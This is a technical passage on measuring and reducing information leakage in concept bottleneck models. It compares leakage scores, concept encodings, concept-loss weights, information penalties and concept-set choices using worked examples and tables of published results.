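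This estimator doesn't need a threshold, so it can pick up patterns that a single tree split only partly captures, and it avoids the bias from searching for the best threshold. Small samples can still produce a positive estimate by chance, so the permutation test remains useful.

### The intervention score and the validation of CTL

To validate the two scores, Parisini and colleagues needed an independent sign of leakage. They used the model's response when a user replaces every predicted concept with its true value. The intervention score is

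S_int = A_ref − A_model

A_model is the accuracy of the model's label predictor on the true concepts. A_ref is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor when it is trained on the true concepts. The score is A_ref − A_model, so if A_ref is 92% and A_model is 80%, the score is 0.12. Subtracting from A_ref separates the damage due to leakage from errors caused by a label predictor that is too simple for the task. The order of the corrections does not matter, because the user corrects all the concepts.

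Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under intervention always means leakage has occurred, but that good performance does not rule it out. The first claim is too strong. If a concept predictor outputs 1 − c for every concept c, its outputs carry exactly the same information as the true concepts, so nothing leaks. But a label predictor trained on those outputs would treat every corrected concept as its opposite, so it would perform poorly under intervention. Training on concept labels makes a complete reversal unlikely, and checking concept accuracy would reveal it immediately.

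In tests on three families of synthetic datasets, CTL and ICL were both near zero for hard models, and the correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. If these are ordinary linear correlations, CTL accounts for 29% to 71% of the variation in the intervention score.

The result for hard models is a weak test. If a hard concept predictor's errors are unrelated to the label, its predictions can't carry more information about the label than the true concepts do, so any sensible estimate of the surplus would be near zero. The correlations are better evidence that CTL helps identify models that respond badly to correction, which matters to anyone who plans to let users intervene. However, they don't establish that CTL gives the right number of bits, because the intervention score is a difference in accuracy and has its own faults.

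Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to trace leakage to its causes, including weak concept supervision and incomplete concept sets.

### The impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two earlier measures in 2023. The oracle impurity score (OIS) covers roughly the same ground as ICL, but it uses small neural networks instead of mutual information. For each pair of concepts, a network learns to predict true concept j from predicted concept i. Its AUC becomes entry π_ij in a table. A second table gives the AUCs when the networks receive the true concept i instead. The score is

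OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖_F

The last part, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three independent concepts, the other two concepts could be predicted from each concept's predicted value with an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 from its true value. If we assume the model predicts each concept perfectly from its own value, the OIS is (2/3) · √(6 × 0.15²), or about 0.24.

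Parisini and colleagues found that the OIS was relatively high even for hard models, probably because the formula counts ordinary prediction errors as impurity. For example, if the true value of each of three related concepts predicts the others with an AUC of 0.80, the hard predictions might reach only 0.75 because some are wrong. The predictions have lost information, but the formula squares the difference between the two AUCs, which removes the minus sign and gives an OIS of 0.08.

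The OIS also varied greatly when they computed it repeatedly for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks from random starting points. It usually varied too much to show a significant difference between models with different amounts of leakage. The score also can't detect extra information about the label, which they found to be the more common problem.

The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect information about a concept in a group of other predicted concepts, so it could reveal leakage that no single pair of concepts shows. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, however, the NIS was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose. They doubt that it measures leakage, and on this evidence neither impurity score adds much to CTL and ICL.

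### Comparing two classifiers

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the working definition of leakage, by training two classifiers. The first, g_b, predicts the label from the true concepts. The second, g_a, predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is

I(y; ĉ | c) ≈ (1/N) · Σ log₂ [ g_a(y_i | ĉ_i, c_i) / g_b(y_i | c_i) ]

where each g is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If g_b gives the correct species of a bird a probability of 0.5 and g_a gives it 0.8, that photograph contributes log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits. A photograph for which the predicted concepts make the correct species look less likely contributes a negative amount.

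The inspection tree is a special case of the two-classifier estimate. Let g_b be the global tree and g_a the mixed model, and let each use the proportions of labels in its leaves as probabilities. The average of −log₂ g on the training examples then equals the weighted average entropy of the leaves. If the sub-trees contain only soft splits, the two-classifier estimate equals the weighted total of their information gains, Σ (n_t / N) · IG_t.

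More flexible classifiers can improve on the tree because they can use all the true and predicted concepts at once. They can find leakage through concepts that are not on a path, and they can avoid false alarms like the one in the crest and wing-bar example if g_b learns that the two true concepts together determine the species.

The estimate depends on how well both classifiers fit. On new data, a classifier's average −log₂ g exceeds the true conditional entropy by some amount, e, because its probabilities are never exactly right. The estimate therefore averages

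I(y; ĉ | c) + e_b − e_a

Suppose the true leakage is 0.10 bits, e_b is 0.02 and e_a is 0.15. The estimate is then −0.03 bits, although true leakage cannot be negative. This can easily happen with little data, because g_a has twice as many inputs as g_b and is harder to train. Temperature scaling reduces the problem by correcting overconfident probabilities. But if g_b fits poorly, the estimate is too high and can be positive even when there is no leakage.

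The method was validated on artificial data with five classes, 500 to 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, and 50 or 200 concepts. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the remaining features supplied the leakage, so leakage should fall as b increases. The leakage estimates, averaged over five runs at each of 30 settings, generally followed this pattern. Estimates from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed it more consistently than those from a random forest or a simple neural network and were rarely negative.

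These tests mainly show that the measure moves in the right direction. They did not compare the estimates with known amounts of leakage, and the predicted concepts came from a formula instead of a trained concept predictor. The measure also behaved as expected in a preliminary test on jointly trained soft models. The method looks useful for comparing models trained on the same data, but there is less reason to trust any single estimate.

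### Two cases in which the measures disagree

Suppose four equally common bird species differ only in whether they have a solid breast (c) and a red head (u). The label is the species, y = (c, u), so c and u are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Annotators recorded only c, but the concept predictor's output for "solid breast" is u, so ĉ = u.

The true concept carries 1 bit about the species, and so does the predicted one. CTL is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. But knowing the true breast pattern leaves two possible species, and the predicted value decides between them:

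I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

CTL compares only amounts of information, so it does not detect when one bit has been replaced by another. Concept accuracy does detect this, because u agrees with c only half the time.

The earlier example with two concepts and a copied label shows the reverse. The true concepts together determine the label, so the predicted values can't add any information about it, and I(y; ĉ | c) is zero. CTL is 0.25 bits because the first predicted value contains more information about the label than the true first concept does. The table compares the two cases, with a tree fitted to uncalibrated values.

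| Measure | "Solid breast" holds head colour | First concept holds the label |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0 bits | 0.25 bits |
| I(y; ĉ \| c) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Weighted total from the tree | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Concept accuracy | 50% | 75% for the first concept, 100% for the second |
| Intervention score | 0 to 0.5, depending on how the label predictor breaks ties | 0.25 if the label predictor uses only the copy |

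In the first case, the bird model needs a concept for head colour. In the second, the concept set is complete, but a reader who interprets the first value literally will still misunderstand the model. I(y; ĉ | c) better indicates what the concept set lacks. The per-concept differences behind CTL better show whether a value contains more information than its name suggests, though they must be used together with concept accuracy.

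### When the label predictor does not use the concepts

A low leakage score also means little if the model bases its predictions on something other than its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of images of fictional robots, which a model must sort into two types using features such as head and foot shape. The training images showed only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the concept set omitted the other four. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of those four.

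They computed CTL and ICL for four kinds of model. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and a probabilistic model uses a random variable. An energy-based model learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. The leakage scores come from one training run of each model, so small differences between them mean little.

The last column gives the result of another experiment, averaged over ten runs. The researchers intervened on selected robots but supplied the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, instead of the true concepts. These interventions corrected nothing, so any loss of accuracy came from replacing the original representation.

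| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with the model's own rounded answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model appears to have almost no leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that, before any intervention, it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts. The link between image and label has a weight of 1, while the link between concepts and label has a weight of only 0.01. After an intervention, the model predicts the label from the concepts alone, which would explain why its accuracy falls even when the concepts stay the same.

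The image is therefore a side channel, a path for unnamed information to reach the label without passing through the concepts. CTL and ICL measure leakage only in the concept values, so they can't detect leakage along this path. The inspection tree would miss it too, because it fits its own label predictor to the concepts.

The standard model's CTL is about 30 times that of the energy-based model, but rounding its concepts doesn't change its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on the true concepts and apparently doesn't use any extra information in the predicted values. CTL measures the information available in the concepts, while the rounding test shows whether the model depends on it.

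Skirzyński and colleagues used the same test on concepts that software had chosen or labelled. When a language model wrote the concepts, a bottleneck model's accuracy on the selected robots fell by 7.8 points, whether it received the true concept values or its own rounded predictions. They conclude that such models rely on leakage, which any intervention removes.

They saw a similar fall in a single training run on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept reduced the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model with human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%.

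Leakage is a plausible explanation, but the intervention method may also have contributed. For the models with automatically labelled concepts, the researchers set each concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. Setting many concepts to extreme values at once could produce combinations that were absent from the label predictor's training data. Using the average score for "present" or "absent" instead would help to test this.

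### Choosing a measure to use with the tree

CTL is the most useful addition when the global tree leaves out many concepts. In the 2021 experiment with odd and even digits, the tree would give a leakage score of zero, while CTL would count any label information in the predicted values as leakage.

You can also compute the CTL difference for a single concept within one leaf of the global tree. A concept on the path to that leaf has a constant true value there, so I(c_i; y) is zero. The difference is therefore the information about the label in the soft concept, which the tree's information gain approximates. If the leaf contains enough examples, the nearest-neighbour estimate can show how much of this information a single threshold missed.

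Some measures require much more computation as the number of concepts grows. For the 112 bird attributes, ICL requires comparisons for 6,216 pairs, which is manageable because it trains no networks. The OIS requires training 12,432 small networks.

| Measure | What it holds fixed or subtracts | Locates leakage by subgroup? | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection tree | Holds fixed the true concepts on one path | Yes, by leaf | One global tree and its sub-trees | To find which examples leakage affects |
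| CTL | Subtracts the label information in the same true concept | Only if computed within each leaf | Two information estimates per concept | To check concepts that the tree does not soften |
| ICL | Subtracts the information that true concepts carry about one another | Only if computed within each leaf | Two information estimates per pair | To check whether one concept's value reveals another |
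| OIS | Subtracts how well true concepts predict one another | No | k(k − 1) small networks | To compare a model with older published results |
| NIS | Leaves the tested concept out of a group of predicted ones | No | Extra trained networks | Not recommended, because hard models score very high |
| Two classifiers | Holds all the true concepts fixed | Yes, by averaging over a chosen subgroup | Two calibrated classifiers and new annotated data | To check the tree's total for false alarms and missed leakage |
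| Intervention score | Subtracts from the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts | Only if computed for each subgroup | One extra label predictor | Before letting users correct concepts |
| Rounding test | Keeps every rounded concept unchanged | Only if computed for each subgroup | No training | To find out whether predictions depend on the extra information |

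## Choosing how concepts are encoded and trained

If the measures show that a model leaks, its designer can change how concept values are encoded for the label predictor and how the model is trained to produce them.

### From a single bit to a vector

The table lists the common encodings from least to most expressive. The example is a photograph for which the predictor gives "solid breast" a probability of 0.83.

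| Encoding | What the label predictor receives | What can pass besides the true concept |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | Patterns in the concept predictor's mistakes |
| Mixed | 1 in the global tree, 0.83 in a sub-tree | The same, plus the predictor's confidence inside extended leaves |
| Probability | 0.83 | The predictor's confidence, for every photograph |
| Logit | 1.59 | The same confidence, in a form that is often easier to use |
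| Vector | A list of numbers, such as 16 | Potentially much of the photograph |

A binary value discards the concept predictor's confidence but keeps its mistakes. Suppose a leaf holds 100 photographs each of species A and B, all showing a solid breast, and the concept predictor wrongly outputs 0 for 5 photographs of A and 25 of B. A label predictor trained on these outputs can learn to predict B from a 0 and A from a 1, which is right for 120 of the 200 photographs, even though the true concept value is 1 for all of them. The mistakes carry 0.06 bits of information about the species.

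An independently trained label predictor receives a 1 for all 200 photographs, so it cannot learn this pattern. The mistakes still send 30 photographs down the wrong branch at test time, where they can reach the right species only by luck. Hard concepts therefore protect best against leakage when combined with independent training. If the label predictor learns from rounded predictions instead, some leakage can return.

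A logit and its probability hold the same information in principle, because either one determines the other, but they differ in how easily a label predictor can use them. Logits of 3 and 8 become probabilities of 0.953 and 0.9997, so a linear layer needs a weight about 100 times larger to respond as strongly to the difference. Rounding also removes some detail, since logits of 20 and 30 both become a probability of exactly 1 at single precision. This may be why squashing the concept values reduced accuracy in the toy problem of Mahinpei and colleagues. Apart from such rounding, CART makes the same splits on probabilities as on logits, so using probabilities instead does almost nothing to protect a tree from leakage.

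### Leakage in concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to recover the accuracy that concept bottlenecks lose. For each concept i, the model computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", then mixes them according to the predicted probability p_i:

v_i = p_i · v_i⁺(x) + (1 − p_i) · v_i⁻(x)

Both vectors depend on the photograph x, so two photographs with the same probability for "solid breast" can give the label predictor very different numbers. Correcting the concept does not remove this extra information, because when a user sets p_i to 1, the label predictor receives v_i⁺(x), which is still computed from the photograph. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), which trains a variant of these models to respond better to corrections, suggests that leakage may help the models respond to corrections, but warns that it may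 make the concepts harder to interpret.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much information beyond the named concepts such representations hold by leaving some known attributes of each image out of the concept set. In MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm, the label was an object's shape, and one omitted attribute was its horizontal position. Like the two-classifier estimate of leakage, their method compares how well the true concepts predict an omitted attribute with and without the model's representation. The fall in uncertainty, as a share of the attribute's entropy, measures how much the representation adds.

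On MPI3D, the concept embedding model removed 43.2% of the uncertainty, compared with 28.1% for a standard concept bottleneck model and 35.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the figures were 27.2%, 18.5% and 19.8%. On Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated images of simple objects, the concept embedding model removed less than the standard model, 15.8% compared with 18.1%. Almudévar and colleagues also tested attributes unrelated to the label, such as orientation in Shapes3D, where the concept embedding model removed 40.9% of the uncertainty and the standard model 20.6%. Its vectors therefore carried a good deal of information that the task did not require.

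Parisini and colleagues regard concepts-task leakage as part of the design of these models, since the vectors are meant to carry more information than the concept alone. They also found interconcept leakage, and no choice of training settings prevented substantial leakage.

An inspection tree that receives only the probabilities p_i misses any other information in the vectors. To capture it, the tree can split further inside each leaf, using individual numbers from the vectors of the concepts on the path. The gains would still estimate leakage, because the true values of those concepts are constant in the leaf. But readers could not interpret a rule such as "the seventh number for solid breast is above 0.3", and searching over more numbers would produce more splits by chance.

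### How accurate the mixed model is

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared the mixed model with trees that use only hard or only soft concepts. The table gives test accuracy on their datasets of digits (Morpho-MNIST), birds and intensive-care patients.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with hard concepts | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| Mixed model, sequential | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
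| Tree with sequential soft concepts | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Ordinary network | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

On the digit data, the mixed model did slightly better than the fully soft tree. A tree is built one split at a time, so more freedom in choosing splits near the root does not guarantee a better tree overall. On the patient data, the published percentages suggest a test set of around 1,000 people, which would mean the three trees' results differ by only about 14 people.

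On the bird data, soft concepts raised the tree's accuracy by 9.1 points, and the mixed model recovered only 0.9 of those points. Leakage may not explain all of the difference, because a tree trained on predicted concepts can also learn to correct the predictor's systematic errors. For example, if the predictor often gives 0.4 to birds that do have a solid breast, the soft tree can set its threshold at 0.35 and recover information about the true breast pattern, whereas rounding turns those values into zeros.

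It is also odd that the mixed model scored almost nine points higher on the birds with jointly trained concepts (56.29%, at a concept weight of λ = 100) than with sequential ones, because joint training at such a high λ should resemble sequential training. A neural label predictor did no better with the joint concepts at this setting, scoring 64.12% with them and 65.23% with sequential ones. The joint values therefore do not seem to have held much more usable information, so the sequential mixed model may have scored too low.

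Calibration is one possible cause. The sequential sub-trees learn their thresholds from calibrated probabilities and the joint sub-trees learn theirs from raw values, but the published test procedure calibrates neither. If the code does the same, the sequential sub-trees compare raw values with thresholds learned from calibrated ones. In the earlier invented example, a bird of species B had a calibrated probability of 0.75, below the threshold of 0.775, but its raw probability was 0.90, so without calibration the sub-tree would classify it as A. The public code should show whether this happened. Until someone checks it, the 47.39% is weak evidence of how much mixing reduces accuracy.

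### Whether the explanation matches the prediction

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also compared the trees with Entropy-Net, a neural label predictor that produces a logical formula for each class. For example, a formula might assign a bird to a species if it has a red head and no long beak. Fidelity is the share of examples for which the formulas give the same answer as the network. All figures below are for sequential training.

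| Dataset | Network accuracy | Formula accuracy | Fidelity of formulas | Fidelity of mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 52.26% | 25.01% | 77.81% | 100% |
| Birds | 65.23% | 42.37% | 46.87% | 100% |
| Patients | 83.34% | 68.94% | 56.11% | 100% |

The network is more accurate than the mixed model on all three datasets, but its formulas often fail to match its predictions. On the patient data, which has only two possible answers, the formulas agreed with the network just 56% of the time. Ragkousis and Parbhoo explain that when concepts are missing, the formulas lack some of the rules they need, so one example can match several classes.

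The mixed model has 100% fidelity by construction, because the path to a leaf that explains a prediction also produces it. This is true of any decision tree, including the fully soft one, which was more accurate than the mixed model on the bird and patient datasets. Fidelity is therefore a reason to use a tree, but it doesn't justify mixing hard and soft concepts.

The formula-accuracy column probably mixes two measures. For the Entropy-Net, it gives an average F1 score, which combines how many members of a class the formula finds with how many of its matches are correct. For the trees, the paper gives exactly the same numbers as for ordinary accuracy, which rarely coincides with F1. Even so, the digit formulas' 25.01% is far enough below the mixed model's 49.62% that the tree's explanations are very likely better there.

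Readers cannot infer what a concept value means from high fidelity alone. The woodpecker rule matches the model's prediction perfectly whether the probability it uses reflects the bird's breast or its head.

### Lowering the concept weight

The table shows how lowering λ in joint training affected accuracy on two of the datasets. "Concepts" means the accuracy of the rounded concept predictions.

| λ | Digits: concepts | Digits: mixed model | Digits: Entropy-Net | Birds: concepts | Birds: mixed model | Birds: Entropy-Net |
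|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.58% | 50.72% | 56.07% | 94.99% | 56.29% | 64.12% |
| 1 | 87.92% | 67.32% | 95.02% | 94.76% | 56.42% | 69.37% |
| 0.1 | 83.38% | 83.16% | 98.17% | 94.21% | 56.55% | 72.26% |

On the digits, the Entropy-Net's accuracy rose from 56% to 95% when λ fell from 100 to 1, even though the concept predictions became less accurate. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from extra information about the digit in those predictions. The mixed model reached only 67% with the same λ. Its accuracy gives a much lower estimate of the leakage in the joint concepts, because a tree with at least 150 images in each leaf can use only part of the leaked information.

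On the bird data, the Entropy-Net's task accuracy rose eight points as λ fell from 100 to 0.1, while its concept accuracy fell by less than one point. A designer who tracked only concept accuracy would barely have noticed the change. A low λ does not always let all the information through, however. On the patient data at λ = 0.1, the Entropy-Net reached 83.74%, still nine points below the ordinary network, and the mixed model reached 82.55%.

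Parisini and colleagues measured leakage directly with their CTL and ICL scores and found that it rose as λ fell. Both this result and the accuracy figures support using the highest λ that gives acceptable label accuracy. But λ values from different papers are not directly comparable, because the effect of λ depends on whether the formula sums or averages the concept losses. Ragkousis and Parbhoo sum them, so with 45 concepts, λ = 1 in their formula gives the concepts as much weight as λ = 45 would if the formula averaged the losses.

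### What the accuracy results leave open

Ragkousis and Parbhoo conclude from these results that mixed models leak less information than fully soft ones. The accuracy table cannot support this conclusion because it contains no leakage measurements. It also lacks the most useful comparison for joint training, an ordinary decision tree fitted to the same jointly trained concepts. The Entropy-Net cannot replace that comparison because it differs from the mixed model both in its label predictor and in where it uses soft values.

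Mixing restricts how much of the information in the concept values the label predictor can use, but it does not change how much information those values hold. If the mixed model and an ordinary tree received probabilities from the same concept predictor, I(y; ĉ | c) would be the same for both. To measure this restriction, one could fit both trees to the same joint concepts and repeat the rounding test on each. If rounding the soft values to zeros and ones lowered the ordinary tree's accuracy by 30 points and the mixed model's by 10, mixing would have reduced the dependence on leakage by two thirds.

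Keeping soft splits inside the leaves does not limit how much leakage occurs there. On the digits at λ = 0.1, the mixed model scored 36 points higher than the hard tree, with all its soft splits inside sub-trees. In a leaf where the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty, a sub-tree can use up to 1 bit of leakage. A designer who wants a limit has to impose one, for example by rejecting sub-trees above a chosen total gain or by reporting the share of predictions that pass through a soft split.

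### When the label predictor is too simple

Leakage can also increase because the label predictor cannot express how the concepts determine the label. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear layer that receives the true concepts as zeros and ones gets at most three of the four combinations right. In joint training, the concept predictor can solve the problem by adjusting its probabilities:

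| True concepts | Predicted probabilities | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.49, 1.00 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.49 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | 0 |

A linear layer can now add the two values and predict 1 when their sum exceeds 1.25. Every probability still rounds to the correct concept value, so concept accuracy is 100%. As with the copied label earlier, the working definition gives zero leakage but CTL is positive. A user who replaces 0.51 with 1 for both concepts will change a correct prediction into a wrong one.

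A decision tree can represent this label without extra information from the concept values, because it can split on one concept and then on the other. A large minimum leaf size can prevent this. If 400 photographs divide equally among the four combinations, the tree needs leaves of 100, so a minimum of 150 makes it too simple to represent the label. Similarly, the tree for the intensive-care patients used a soft split when the minimum was 150, but split on a true concept when it was 70.

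Leaf size also limits how much leakage the tree can use. In a separate test on the digits, Ragkousis and Parbhoo obtained these accuracies:

| Minimum leaf size | Mixed model, sequential | Mixed model, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 49.6% | 56.0% |
| 20 | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 55.2% | 70.8% |

Reducing the minimum leaf size from 150 to 20 helped both versions, perhaps because the tree could use more of the true concepts. Reducing it from 20 to 5 gained the sequential version almost nothing but gained the joint version 11 points. Both versions have the same global tree, so most of the joint version's gain in that step probably came from leakage in its concept values. A moderate leaf size seems best here, but the right number depends on the data. The designer can lower the minimum until accuracy with hard concepts stops improving on new examples, then fit the sub-trees.

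In the joint version of the mixed model, a simple label predictor can still cause leakage, even with a tree. The linear layer used during joint training shapes the concept values before the tree receives them. If the label depends on combinations of concepts, this layer can push the concept predictor towards values like those in the four-row table, which the tree would not have needed. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network should reduce this pressure.

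### Penalising extra information

Some methods limit how much information a concept value can carry. An early example is GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues presented in 2022 as leak-proof. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) groups it with methods that model concepts as probability distributions instead of fixed values. At test time, GlanceNets rejects inputs likely to cause leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that its assumptions about how the concepts are distributed may not hold in practice.

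Almudévar and colleagues take a more direct approach. They point out that ordinary training rewards a concept value for predicting its concept but never penalises it for holding other information. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds this penalty. It shares the abbreviation MCBM with Ragkousis and Parbhoo's mixed model, but the two are unrelated.

The Minimal model represents each concept j by a value z_j, which is the output of a network, f_j(x), plus random noise. Training maximises

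label fit + β · Σ_j concept fit_j − γ · Σ_j KL_j

Label fit and concept fit are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct label and concepts. β and γ are the weights of the concept term and the penalty. KL_j is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of z_j for this photograph is from a fixed distribution that depends only on the true value of concept j.

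For a yes-or-no concept, that fixed distribution is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is simply

KL_j = (f_j(x) − t_j)² / 2

where t_j is 3 or −3. All photographs with a solid breast are pulled towards the same value, whatever else they show. An ordinary concept loss is satisfied with any large positive number, so it leaves room for one species to sit at 4 and another at 9.

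The penalty also gives an upper limit on leakage. The average KL_j is at least I(z_j; x | c_j), the information that z_j holds about the photograph beyond the true concept. Because the noise is independent for each concept, the sum of these averages is also an upper limit on the model's total leakage about the label. If the average squared distance from the target is 0.1, one concept can leak at most 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits. For 45 such concepts the limit is 3.2 bits, which is too loose to be reassuring when the label, one of 200 species, has at most 7.64 bits of entropy.

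This limit depends on the noise. Suppose f_j(x) is 2.98 for every photograph of species A and 3.02 for every photograph of species B. The penalty is tiny, and with the noise added, a threshold at 3 would be right only 51% of the time. If the noise is removed at inference, the same threshold separates the species perfectly. An inspection tree for a Minimal model should therefore receive the noisy values if the label predictor does.

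Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. Each cell below gives the share of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the representation removes, followed by label accuracy. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs. The autoregressive model passes only binary concepts to its label predictor and uses its earlier concept predictions to help predict later ones.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | AwA2 |
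|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% | 1.4% / 91.1% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% / 24.2% | 18.4% / 29.7% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 3.9% / 75.5% | 1.6% / 89.9% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 90.6% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 0.9% / 90.1% |
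| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

With a high γ, the Minimal model's accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D fell to about the level of the autoregressive model. This is presumably close to the highest accuracy the named concepts allow, so most of the standard model's accuracy on these two datasets came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss is not a fault, since the predictions depend less on unnamed information. That is fair if the purpose is to make each concept value represent the concept it is named after, but someone who needs accurate predictions would have to add concepts.

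The attribute measure can understate leakage. On Shapes3D with a low γ, the representation contained almost no information about the omitted attributes, but the model still predicted the label perfectly. Models restricted to the concepts reached only about 30% accuracy. Much information about the label must therefore have passed through the concept values, and the measure missed it because it covered only floor and wall colour. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts would have revealed this leakage.

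This also complicates the choice of γ. In practice nobody knows the omitted attributes, so Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing γ with measures that need only the concepts and the representation. One is the oracle impurity score, whose rank correlation with their attribute measure ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across the datasets. But a score that correlates with the attribute measure may miss the same leakage, so γ should also be high enough that label accuracy falls to what the true concepts support.

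The penalty worked much less well on photographs than on the simple generated scenes. On CIFAR-10, even a high γ reduced the attribute information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. On the bird photographs it fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, though the second figure is uncertain by about one point. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy barely fell. On the bird photographs it was 96.3% for the standard model and 95.8% for the Minimal model with a high γ. A designer can therefore try the penalty without lowering concept accuracy much, but should still check the result for leakage.

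### Fixing the vectors in advance

The extra information in a concept embedding model comes from vectors that change with each photograph. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* (2026) introduces StaticCEM, which uses the same concept vectors for every input. It removes the variation with vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the closest one from a short fixed list.

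*Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) explains that a choice among K fixed vectors carries at most log₂ K bits, however many numbers each vector contains. With one vector for "solid breast" and one for "no solid breast", the limit is 1 bit, the same as for a hard concept. A linear label predictor also gains nothing from using vectors, because each vector adds a constant amount to its score, just as a 0 or a 1 would.

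The claim that StaticCEM resists leakage in theory is therefore reasonable, but like hard concepts, it can still leak label information if the model chooses the wrong vector more often for one species than for another. If the label loss influences that choice during training, it may even encourage mistakes that help predict the label. Checking concept accuracy for each species would help reveal these uneven errors.

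A related design keeps fixed vectors but adds an input-dependent adjustment. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) calls its version a mixture of concept embeddings model. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the calibrated concept probability. This factor is zero at p = 0.5, which removes the adjustment, and rises to 0.53 at p = 0.9 and 0.92 at p = 0.99. The design is meant for inputs unlike the training data, where leaked information can make corrections fail. It does little to limit leakage on photographs like those in the training data, because the predictor is usually confident about them.

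StaticCEM also adds a limited amount of input information back into its vectors, because fixed concepts alone may predict less accurately than the full input. It uses an information-bottleneck objective to control how much is added. The StaticCEM paper calls this benign leakage and reports that the resulting model matches or exceeds the best existing methods. The added information recovers accuracy that the named concepts could not provide, so a designer who does not want unnamed information in the concept values has to look for better concepts instead.

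## Choosing which concepts to include and how to arrange them

Leakage cannot exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. The choice of concepts sets this limit, while the encoding and the training method determine how close a model's leakage comes to it. Adding the right concept can both reduce leakage and raise accuracy.

### What happens when concepts are missing

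Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this on the bird photographs. They started with a few groups of attributes, such as bill shape or wing colour, and added one group at a time. After each addition, they rebuilt the mixed model and summed the information gains of its soft splits. With few concepts, the global tree was small and sub-trees extended more of its leaves. The total gain fell as the concept set grew.

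As explained earlier, the gain could have fallen this way even with random probabilities, so the curve may mostly reflect the gain's upper limit, H(y | c), which is the uncertainty about the species that remains once the concepts are known. If a concept set divides equally common bird species into groups of k that it can't tell apart, log₂ k bits of uncertainty remain. A single attribute shared by half of the 200 species leaves groups of 100, or 6.64 bits, while the full set of 112 attributes leaves no uncertainty.

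Parisini and colleagues ran a better test on three artificial datasets. They removed about a third of the concepts from each and trained soft models jointly at low, intermediate and high concept weights. The table's reference accuracy comes from a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The last column is calculated from the published label formulas, assuming an even spread of examples for the two image datasets. TabularToy resembles the 2021 problem with three random numbers, but its numbers have a correlation of 0.25. The first two concepts therefore differ in about 42% of examples, and the label depends on the missing third concept only in those examples.

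| Dataset | Concepts removed | Reference accuracy before | Reference accuracy after | H(y \| c) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numbers) | 1 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.42 bits |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 2 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.67 bits |
| 3dshapes (solid objects) | 2 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 | about 1 bit |

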